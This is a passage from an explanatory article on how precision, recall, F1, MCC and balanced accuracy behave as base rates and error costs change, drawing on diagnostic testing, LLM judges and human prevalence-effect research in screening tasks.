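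F2 puts the extremely sensitive test first but ranks the sensitive test above the highly sensitive one, which is wrong by the doctors' standard. F3 puts all four in the right order. But if 12.5% of patients have cancer instead of 20%, the extremely sensitive test leads to about 11 more biopsies than the sensitive test for each extra cancer found. Doctors who accept at most 10 should now choose the sensitive test, but F3 still ranks the extremely sensitive one first. Assel and Vickers conclude that users should state directly how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one more cancer. Doctors can answer that more easily than they can say whether recall is two or three times as important as precision.

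### Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy

Two other measures use all four outcomes. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary statistical correlation between a judge's answers and the truth, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

MCC = (hits × correct rejections − misses × false alarms) / √(flagged × unflagged × positives × negatives)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to +1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The formula is undefined for a program that calls every "water" a noun, because leaving no cases unflagged makes the denominator zero, but Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is a sensible value here. They recommend MCC over F1 because a judge can score high on MCC only by handling both positive and negative cases well.

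Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it gives the positive and negative classes equal weight however many cases are in each. Unlike MCC and F1, it doesn't depend on the base rate.

| Measure | A, half of cases positive | B, half of cases positive | A, a tenth positive | B, a tenth positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
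| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

F1 is higher for Judge B when half the cases are positive, but higher for Judge A when the base rate is below about 38%. Balanced accuracy is the same for both judges at every base rate, so it favours neither but shows no difference between them.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for a particular purpose. Developers often use a language model as a judge to measure how frequently other models break a rule, and then compare those frequencies. If the true share of violations is x, the judge will report

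recall × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. J rises and falls with balanced accuracy, and a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference.

In one example, two judges assess 1,000 answers, 83 of which are violations. The more liberal judge finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while the more conservative one finds 47 and raises 69. The conservative judge has the higher F1, at 0.47 against 0.45, but the liberal judge has the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 against 0.75. If two models' actual violation rates differed by 10 percentage points, the measured difference would be 6.1 points with the liberal judge and 4.9 with the conservative one.

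Collot and colleagues conclude that the liberal judge is better. That is true for comparing models, but the liberal judge is worse for estimating the number of violations. There are 83 violations, and the liberal judge flags 196 answers while the conservative judge flags 116.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of models 75% of the time, and picking by F1 did so 62% of the time. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage might differ among judges that developers would seriously consider.

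Balanced accuracy is most useful when the test has a different mix of cases from the one the judge will face, or when the aim is to compare groups. MCC suits a test with a realistic mix, where many false alarms should lower the score. F1 is still reasonable when nobody can count the negatives. None of the three shows whether a judge tends to miss cases or wrongly flag them, and Lipton and colleagues say that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone.

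### Why tuning for F1 favours flagging

F1 can also change how a judge behaves, because developers often choose the threshold that maximizes it. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the cases it rates at 30% are positive. Lipton and colleagues showed that the threshold that maximizes F1 is then half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of flagged cases and positive cases. Suppose the classifier flags one more case, which has a probability p of being positive. The numerator grows by 2p on average and the denominator grows by 1, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than the current F1. To maximize F1, the classifier should therefore keep flagging less and less likely cases until p falls to half the F1 it has reached. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gets the same result with calculus.

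F1 cannot exceed 1, so this threshold cannot exceed 50%. A threshold of 50% gives the highest accuracy because it flags only cases that are more likely positive than negative. Tuning for F1 also flags some cases that are probably negative. How far the threshold falls below 50% depends on how good the classifier is, as the standard bell-curve model shows for a base rate of 10%.

| | d' = 2 | d' = 1 |
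|---|---|---|
| Best possible F1 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Probability needed to flag a case, when tuned for F1 | 31% | 17% |
| Cases flagged per 100 positives, when tuned for F1 | 103 | 163 |
| Cases flagged per 100 positives, with a threshold of 50% | 62 | 8 |

The weaker classifier flags far too many cases under one rule and almost none under the other, though its evidence is the same.

Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier has no information and gives every case the same probability, its expected F1 is highest when it flags everything. They met this problem when they built a system to choose subject labels for medical papers from a list of 26,853. They tuned it for macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for each label and averages the results, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The system then attached several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a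 third of the papers, but the average over all labels hid the problem. The system had almost no information about which papers concerned platypuses, and its best F1 for that label was below 0.0005. The threshold was half that value, and a great many papers exceeded it.

The threshold also depends on the other cases in the set. A judge maximizing F1 should flag a case with a 10% probability of being positive if it is the most likely positive in the set, because F1 is 0 when nothing is flagged. If the set also contains many cases with a 50% probability, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 33%, so the judge should not flag the 10% case.

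In practice, developers choose the threshold by trying several on a sample. Lipton and colleagues show by simulation that when positive cases are very rare and the classifier's scores are unrelated to the true labels, a very high threshold may look best on the sample by chance. The classifier then flags almost nothing.

The theorem also explains why F1 was highest for the specific cancer test, even though tuning for F1 usually means flagging more. That test has an F1 of 0.60, so an extra biopsy raises F1 only if the chance of cancer is above 30%. About 18% of the 4,220 extra biopsies that the extremely sensitive test calls for find cancer, which is too few to raise F1 but more than the 10% the doctors require. A threshold tuned for F1 is therefore too high for the doctors, and it can be too low for someone who only wants an accurate count, because F1 doesn't reflect what either of them needs.

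### Counting values in text

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) shows how this affects an accurate count. Political scientists use classifiers to measure how often parties and newspapers appeal to values such as security, achievement or concern for nature. Yeste and Rosso tested a combination of three small language models that gives each sentence a probability for each of 19 values. They compared its counts with expert labels on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, using three ways of setting the probability thresholds.

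| Threshold | Value mentions found, compared with the experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every value | 39% too few | 0.284 |
| The one that gives the highest macro-F1 on other labelled texts | 28% too many | 0.335 |
| Set for each value so that the classifier finds it as often as the experts did in those texts | Within 1% | 0.336 |

Every row used the same classifier and probabilities, and only the thresholds differed. The second row's thresholds turned under-diagnosis into over-diagnosis. The third row's thresholds removed the over-diagnosis without lowering macro-F1, but someone who looked only at that score would have had no reason to prefer these better thresholds.

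For a best macro-F1 of 0.335, the theorem predicts a threshold of about 17%, but the chosen thresholds were between 23% and 29%. Yeste and Rosso attribute the gap to the classifier's overconfidence, since only 18% to 20% of the sentences it scored in that range expressed the value. Once we correct for this, the prediction is close.

Matching the experts' frequencies worked for the whole collection because the new texts resembled the labelled ones. It did much worse for texts from a single source language, where the total was off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%. A correct total can also hide many errors, because false alarms and misses cancel out when there are equal numbers of each.

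Prompted language models had a larger bias. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, found 86% too many value mentions when given labelled examples in its prompt. A version that first decided whether a sentence expressed any value found 61% too many. After further training on the experts' labels, the same model found 54% too few. Each result comes from one run of a 2024 model, so they don't show how current models would perform.

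In the study, the classifier's error rates also differed between groups, whereas the case for balanced accuracy assumes they are the same. For the value of concern for others' equality and welfare, its false-alarm rate was 8.1% in manifestos and 2.8% in news, and its recall was 55% and 41%. Manifestos also expressed this value more often, and the extra flags there offset the shrinkage that Youden's J predicts. With thresholds matched to the experts' frequencies, differences between manifestos and news were about the right size. Differences between source languages, however, shrank by about 40%. A judge's J on a mixed test set therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the judge will preserve a particular comparison.

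### The gap between precision and recall as a warning

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) uses precision minus recall to find problems in codebooks, the written rules that tell people and language models how to label texts. The difference is positive when a judge assigns a label too rarely and negative when the judge assigns it too often. Tai and Li pick the label with the largest gap in either direction, check that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and then read some of the disputed texts to find the cause.

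Tai and Li had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, label news reports of political violence in Pakistan. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.46, so the model used the label only about half as often as the human coders had. When Tai and Li read the reports, they found that the human labels were inconsistent, so the low recall may not mean that the model was too reluctant to use the label. Coders had marked some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses as attacks on civilians and other, nearly identical reports as attacks on fighters. Tai and Li left the labeling rule as it was because rewording it to raise the model's F1 would not have settled which labels were right.

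In a second set, the model sorted politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claimed credit, shared it, shifted blame or described events. It labelled 70 statements descriptive, though the set contained only 50, which gave a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.82. The fault lay in the codebook. Under one passage, coders were to treat statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, but under another they could count statements about the future as claiming credit. Tai and Li rewrote the rule so that such statements were descriptive only if they credited nobody in particular. On new texts, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65 and the average over the four labels rose from 0.65 to 0.68, although F1 for descriptive statements fell slightly. The change did not produce the same gains with another model, Gemma-4-31B.

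The warning sign, a gap between precision and recall, also depends on the mix of texts, because precision does. Tai and Li chose their sample so that all four labels were well represented, and 29% of its statements were descriptive, compared with 60.5% in the full collection. If the model's error rates stayed the same in the full collection, precision would rise from 0.59 to about 0.84, just above recall, and the model would call slightly too few statements descriptive. The codebook would still contradict itself, but the gap that revealed this would almost disappear.

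## How base rates and costs decide which threshold is best

Judges A and B are equally accurate only when half the cases are positive. The table applies each judge's recall and false-alarm rate to two sets of 1,000 cases, one with 500 positives and one with 50.

| | A, 500 positives | B, 500 positives | A, 50 positives | B, 50 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 154 | 33 | 15 | 3 |
| False alarms | 33 | 154 | 63 | 293 |
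| Precision | 91% | 75% | 35% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% | 92% | 70% |

In the second set, 950 cases can produce false alarms and only 50 can produce misses, so A now has the higher F1. Judge A is still conservative, but four fifths of its errors are now false alarms.

The base rate at which a judge's two errors are equally common follows from the error rates. If b is the base rate, misses make up b × (1 − H) of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − b) × FA. The two are equal when

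b = FA / (FA + 1 − H)

This gives the 18% mentioned earlier for Judge A, and 82% for Judge B. Below that base rate, false alarms outnumber misses, so if positives are rare enough, most errors will be false alarms for any judge who ever raises one. For Grok, on the chatbot answers described earlier, that base rate is 19%. Most of its errors in that test were misses, but if only 5% of a company's answers were violations, the same error rates would produce about 12 misses and 56 false alarms per 1,000 answers.

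### Why a balanced test set misstates precision

Doctors have known about this problem for over a century. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914) considers a test that is positive in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If half the patients tested have the disease, 90% of the positive results are right, but if 1% have it, only 8% are. Such tests seemed reliable in practice because doctors tried new and troublesome ones mainly on patients who probably had the disease.

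Bayes' rule gives the general relation. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds that a flagged case is positive = odds before judging × (H / FA)

Judge A's hit rate is about 10.4 times its false-alarm rate (H / FA). When half the cases are positive, the odds before judging are 1 to 1, so a flagged case has odds of 10.4 to 1, or a 91% chance of being positive. When 5% are positive, the odds start at 1 to 19, and A's flag raises them only to 0.54 to 1, or a 35% chance.

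Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, compares two clinics that use the same test, with a recall of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A positive result is right 74% of the time in the clinic where a quarter of patients have the disease, and 8% of the time in the clinic where 1% have it. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a well-known mammogram problem with nearly the same answer as the second clinic. A woman with a 1% risk of breast cancer has a scan with a recall of 79.2% and a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. If the scan looks malignant, her risk rises to 7.7%.

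Research samples often contain a far higher share of positives than a judge will meet in use. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, 90 of the 156 people who took a memory test were told to fake a brain injury, a base rate of 57.7%. One cut-off caught 41.1% of the fakers and wrongly flagged 25% of the others, which gives a precision of 69%. If 5% of a clinic's patients were faking, the same cut-off would have a precision of about 8%.

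A reader who knows both base rates can make this correction without retesting the judge. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a version for classifiers that give each case a probability. If half the cases in training were positive and the true base rate is b, a probability of p should become

b × p / [b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)]

With a base rate of 5%, a case that the classifier rates at 80% has only a 17% chance of being positive, and a case needs a rating of 95% to have an even chance.

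The correction assumes that the positives and negatives in use resemble those in the test and that only their proportions change. It also needs an accurate false-alarm rate, which a balanced test set may not provide. Suppose a judge catches 90% of 500 positives and wrongly flags 5 of 500 negatives. The measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. Across that range, precision stays above 97% when half the cases are positive, but at a base rate of 1% it could be anything from 28% to 73%. A test of a judge meant for rare cases therefore needs many negatives.

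### Doing better than no judge at all

At a base rate of 5%, someone who flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time, more often than Judge A or Judge B. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this comparison the standard for psychological tests. A test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. They complained that readers could seldom check this because base rates were "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also saw colleagues treat a sign's recall as its precision.

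Vrieze gives an example from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with a scale that psychologists use to detect exaggerated symptoms. When the base rate of exaggeration is 45%, a cut-off of 100 on that scale classifies 88% of people correctly, against 55% for calling everyone honest. When the base rate is 16%, the same cut-off classifies 84% correctly, no better than calling everyone honest, and a cut-off of 90 does worse, at 74%. The memory test for faked brain injuries does worse than calling everybody a faker, even at its own high base rate. The cut-off described above is right about 55% of the time, against 57.7% for calling everybody a faker.

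Yet the lower MMPI cut-off catches every exaggerator in these figures, and calling everyone honest catches none. Whether the cut-off is worse than calling everyone honest depends on how much each kind of error matters. Counting correct decisions, as Meehl and Rosen do in their comparison, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. They seldom are, and missing a rare case is often the more harmful error. Margineantu, in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, argues that this difference in harm is usually the main problem with imbalanced data.

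### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose a case has a probability p of being positive, and correct answers cost nothing. Flagging it costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it costs p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the judge should flag cases that are more likely positive than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should flag any case with more than a 10% probability of being positive. Doctors who will accept ten biopsies to find one cancer, as in Assel and Vickers's example, are using that ratio, since nine of the ten are false alarms.

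Elkan writes the same rule as a probability threshold, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. He points out that it can be right to act as if something is true when it probably isn't, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The best threshold therefore depends on the size of the payment. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

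In this example correct answers have value too, so the "cost" of an error means how much worse it is than the right answer to the same case. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. In a widely used set of German loan data, lending to someone who defaults costs the bank 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and either correct decision costs nothing. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, and a good loan earns a profit. The inconsistency makes a bank's total results wrong but doesn't change the threshold. That is a one-in-six chance of default either way, because the wrong decision is still worse than the right one by 5 for customers who default and by 1 for those who repay.

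To turn this rule into a criterion, let L be how many times likelier the evidence is to come from a positive case than from a negative one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are b / (1 − b) × L, so the judge should flag it when

L > [(1 − b) / b] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 as part of signal detection theory. In the model with two equally wide bell curves, evidence at a distance x above the midpoint has an L of e raised to the power d' × x. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

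c = ln{[(1 − b) / b] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)} / d'

The formula gives the −0.4 quoted earlier for people who earned four times as much for a correct "high" as for a correct "low". For a judge with a d' of 2, like A and B, it gives these values:

| Base rate | Equal costs | A miss is 10 times as bad | A miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.15 | −2.30 |
| 5% | +1.47 | +0.32 | −0.83 |
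| 1% | +2.30 | +1.15 | 0 |

At a base rate of 5% and with equal costs, both judges are too liberal, even Judge A. A judge with a criterion of +1.47 would raise only 6 false alarms in 1,000 cases but miss 34 of the 50 positives. That is 40 errors, compared with 79 for Judge A and 50 for someone who flags nothing. Minimising errors can therefore mean missing most of the positives. A weaker judge should rely on the base rate even more. With a d' of 1, the best criterion is +2.94, and the judge would find fewer than one of the 50 positives on average.

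The relative harm of the two errors can reverse this. Replacing A with B at this base rate prevents 12 misses and adds about 230 false alarms, so B is better only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A is better than flagging nothing once a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, B should replace A only when more than half the cases are positive, but B has the higher F1 from a base rate of 38%. Switching at 38% would be correct if a miss were 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, but people who report F1 haven't chosen that ratio.

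### When nobody adjusts the threshold

Swets and colleagues found that few fields used the formula, although commercial weather forecasters had adopted it by the 1970s. Their main example of a field that neglected it is HIV blood testing in the 1980s. Each manufacturer set its own test's threshold, and the thresholds varied without any published reason. Two of the tests were about equally good at telling infected blood from uninfected, but one caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, while the other caught 92% with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

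The thresholds also stayed the same when the tests moved from screening donated blood to diagnosing people, and from one population to another. Estimated infection rates ranged from 0.03% among low-risk blood donors to 45% at methadone clinics. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best threshold for the donors would require a result about 3,000 times as likely from infected blood as from uninfected blood. At the clinics, that ratio would be close to 1. The thresholds in use were between 0.4 and 1.2 for all groups. With the second test's error rates, about 94% of positive results at the clinics would be correct, compared with less than 1% among the donors.

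Treating the two errors as equally bad is unrealistic for donated blood, however. If giving a patient infected blood is 3,000 times as bad as throwing away a clean pint, the best figure for donors also falls to about 1, and the manufacturers' thresholds look reasonable. That argument does not apply to telling a healthy person that they may have HIV, which does far more harm than wasting a pint of blood. Laboratories did follow up positive results with a second, more conclusive test. But Swets and colleagues report that in a company where 0.3% of employees were infected, six out of seven who tested positive on both tests would still have been uninfected.

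Inspecting aircraft wings for cracks is harder still, because a miss may kill passengers but cracks are very rare. Suppose one wing in 10,000 is cracked and missing a crack is 10,000 times as bad as grounding a sound aircraft. The two factors almost cancel, so the best criterion is about zero. An inspector with a d' of 2 would then ground nearly 1,900 sound aircraft for each crack found. This is still the best threshold for that inspector under the formula, but an airline could hardly operate that way. Better evidence, such as a second kind of scan for the flagged wings, would help more than a different threshold.

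In practice, inspectors seem to have had no common threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians examined them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. Their false-alarm rates ran from 0 to almost 100%. Accuracy also varied greatly between bases, so differences in skill explain part of the spread, but Swets and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had tried to control the thresholds.

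One reason for avoiding the formula is that someone has to put numbers on the costs. Vrieze shows how much the decision depends on those numbers, using the example of a patient who has a plan for suicide but denies intending it, and whose risk is about 1%. The patient should stay at home if a missed suicide counts as 225 and an unnecessary hospital stay as 100, but should go to hospital if they count as 1,000 and 1. Vrieze made up both sets of numbers, and asks whose costs should count and how anyone could measure them. But the decision doesn't require exact figures. At a risk of 1%, hospital is the better choice if a missed suicide is more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stay, and a doctor or a court may be able to judge that without putting a number on either.

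### When a lopsided profile is rational

The best threshold is rarely neutral, so a judge who makes one error far more often than the other may be deciding well. Smoke detectors are the standard example. If an undetected fire is 1,000 times as bad as a needless alarm, a detector should sound whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 0.1%, even though nearly all the alarms near that threshold will be false. Biologists apply this smoke-detector principle to defences such as fear, because an animal loses far less by fleeing from a harmless rustle in the grass than by failing to flee from a predator.

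Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced in 2000, extends the idea to human beliefs. If one error harmed our ancestors more than the other over many generations, natural selection should have left people inclined to make the less harmful one. The theory's best-known claims are that men should tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, because a missed chance to reproduce was a serious loss for them, and that women should underestimate men's commitment, because trusting the wrong man could mean raising a child alone.

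The trouble with such explanations is that every threshold is best for some weighting of misses against false alarms. At a base rate of 5%, Judge A's threshold is best if a miss is 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and Judge B's is best if a miss is 52 times as bad. Anyone who infers the weighting from a judge's behaviour will therefore always find the behaviour rational. Nobody can measure how much these errors harmed our ancestors, so a theorist has plenty of freedom to choose a convenient weighting.

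The theory is more convincing when it predicts in advance that a bias will disappear where the costs of errors change. Haselton and Buss found that men rated their own sisters' sexual interest lower than other women's, as the theory predicts. Other researchers found no scepticism about men's commitment in women past menopause, who no longer risk a pregnancy without support. These results support the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of costs. Men know their sisters better than they know other women, and older women have more experience of men, so the judges' evidence changes too.

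Some findings can also be explained without the costs of errors. People may project their own level of interest onto others. There is also evidence that men are worse than women at telling friendliness from sexual interest, and more often mistake each for the other. In signal detection terms this is a lower d', but anyone who counted only men's overestimates of interest could mistake it for a liberal threshold.

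Even when the costs of errors are known, they can justify acting on a case without justifying the belief that it is positive. A doctor can order a biopsy at a 10% risk while thinking that the patient probably doesn't have cancer. This matters when one judge flags cases and another person decides what to do about them. If the judge has already lowered the threshold because misses are costly, that person may overreact by taking each flag to mean "probably positive", or count the same costs twice by lowering the threshold again. The judge can prevent both mistakes by reporting a probability instead of a verdict, provided that the probability is right for the current base rate.

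## How human judges respond when cases are rare

As positive cases become rarer, people usually miss a larger share of them and wrongly flag a smaller share of the negatives. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The base-rate corrections described earlier don't account for it, because they assume that a judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same as positives become rarer.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, using a search task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts this result and lists later experiments that found the effect with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. A test in which half the bags contain a weapon will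 therefore overstate the share of weapons a screener would catch at an airport.

### A higher threshold or a shorter search

Someone searching a bag has to decide whether each object is a weapon and when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that when weapons are rare, people need more evidence before calling an object a weapon, and they stop looking sooner when they have found nothing.

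A simpler explanation was that people who nearly always answer "no" start answering too fast. If so, people who nearly always answer "yes" should speed up too. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, but people did not answer "yes" any faster, according to the part of their abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. They also found that people's criterion and response times for "no" changed with the base rate, while d' and response times for "yes" did not.

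It is hard to tell from error counts alone whether a judge has raised the threshold or cut the search short. Suppose Judge B gives up on a fifth of all bags before reaching the object that matters, and answers "no". Recall falls from 93% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 31% to 25%. The formulas then give a d' of 1.3 instead of 2 and a c of about 0 instead of −0.5, although B still applies the same threshold to every object B looks at. Asking B to flag things more readily would not help with the bags B hardly searched.

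*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, which is that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. Like a shortened search, this would lower recall without changing how people judge what they look at.

Still, most of the measured change looks like a change of threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations more conservative at the lower base rate, while d' did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably in either respect. The direction of the shift is much less doubtful than its size. The average is probably too high, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and Caruso and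 colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

People may also respond to how rare one kind of target is within a broader category. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. But if rarity explains much of the gap, a screener's overall recall could hide very poor recall for the least common threats.

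### Cancers added to routine screening

The best evidence from working professionals comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. These scans carried invented names, and one radiologist read each. Adding them raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

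| | Routine screening (about 1% cancer) | Study session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d' (calculated from these rates) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c (calculated from these rates) | +0.16 | −0.28 |

Chance could explain the difference in false alarms but not easily the difference in misses. When six radiologists read the same images in the study session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening, and at least one found each of the other eight.

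The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the clinic, radiologists had their usual workload and believed that the patients were real, while in the study session they knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would reduce misses there. Interruptions or time pressure could have increased them, and could explain why d' was lower there. Nobody could vary the base rate alone, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would require thousands of healthy scans. The 30% is also not an estimate of the clinic's usual miss rate, because some of the cancers came from older scans that radiologists had originally read as normal.

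Evans and colleagues suggest that becoming cautious about rare things is usually sensible but may be harmful in cancer screening. Their experiment can't show whether the radiologists were too conservative in the clinic, because it did not measure how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If that ratio had been the same in the experimental session and the clinic, the best criterion would have risen by about 3 between them, but the radiologists' criterion rose by only 0.44. At a base rate of 1%, their clinical threshold would be best if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as calling back a healthy woman, and too conservative only if a miss were worse than that.

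### When people widen the category instead

Five years later, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported the opposite effect. The researchers showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple. The judgments of students who saw a constant mix did not shift.

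The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the change was sudden, and when the researchers warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people narrowed the category instead. Categories also widened in more complex judgements. People who saw fewer threatening faces began to see neutral faces as threatening, and people who reviewed fewer unethical research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones.

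These people became more liberal judges as positives became rarer, and such a change can hide the decline in positives. Suppose the base rate falls from 50% to 6% while a judge moves from Judge A's threshold to Judge B's. The share of cases flagged falls only from 38% to 35%. If the judge had kept A's threshold, the share would have fallen to 10%. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their success for this reason. The shift in this example may be larger than the one in their experiments, but a smaller shift would still hide part of the decline.

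### Feedback, ambiguity and search

Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right, whereas people in many search experiments did after every trial. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this mattered by having people classify the blue and purple dots both with and without feedback. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% partway through. When blue dots were rare, people became more conservative with feedback and more liberal without it, while their d' hardly changed. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, found the same conservative shift with feedback, but the liberal shift without feedback appeared only among people who had not just finished the version with feedback.

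Lyu and colleagues explain this as people trying to correct imbalances that the base rate causes in the answers or errors they can observe. If the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, a neutral judge with a d' of 2 who keeps the same threshold says "yes" to 23% of cases instead of 50%. Without feedback, the judge may conclude that "yes" has become too rare an answer and lower the threshold. With feedback, the judge sees about nine false alarms for every miss, instead of one, and raises the threshold to avoid them.

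This explanation doesn't seem to fit the mammogram study, since radiologists rarely find out at once whether they were right. But they already know that cancer is rare, so they have no reason to treat a long run of "no" answers as a sign of excessive caution. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) cites an experiment in which people became more conservative even without feedback, because the researchers told them the base rate before each block. Levari's warning that blue dots would become rarer didn't have this effect, perhaps because it gave no figure or because "blue" has no agreed boundary.

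Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe used a task with a somewhat clearer standard. Novices and medical professionals decided which white blood cells were blasts, abnormal cells that often indicate leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more conservative when the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted reliably. Professionals who started without feedback already had a criterion (c) of +0.37 when half the cells were blasts, possibly because they were used to seeing fewer at work. Novices who started without feedback had a c of about 0. Novices who had just finished a block with feedback and few blasts kept a c of about +0.9 even when half the cells were blasts again.

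Based on this and earlier work, Lyu and colleagues suggest that people widen a category most reliably when its boundary is vague and they know neither the base rate nor whether they are right. Yet Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found signs of widening when people searched for the letter T among Ls, even though that category is not vague. With feedback, people missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did, and they gave up sooner on displays without a target. Without feedback, misses and search times did not change reliably, but false alarms rose when targets were rarer.

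The wider search literature doesn't show such a clear reversal. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the conservative shift larger by about one standard deviation. Since the average shift was 1.8, people without feedback must usually have become more conservative too, only less so. Feedback therefore seems to affect the size of the shift in any task, but its absence reverses the direction only in some tasks. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback probably also overstate the conservative shift in jobs where people seldom learn of their mistakes.

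Experimenters have used feedback to counteract the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more liberal for some time after targets became rare again. Other experimenters falsely told people they had missed targets. This also raised detection, but Lyu and Levari's team note that it produced more false alarms and that people are unlikely to keep trusting feedback they know is unreliable.

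### Radiologists who flag more and also miss more

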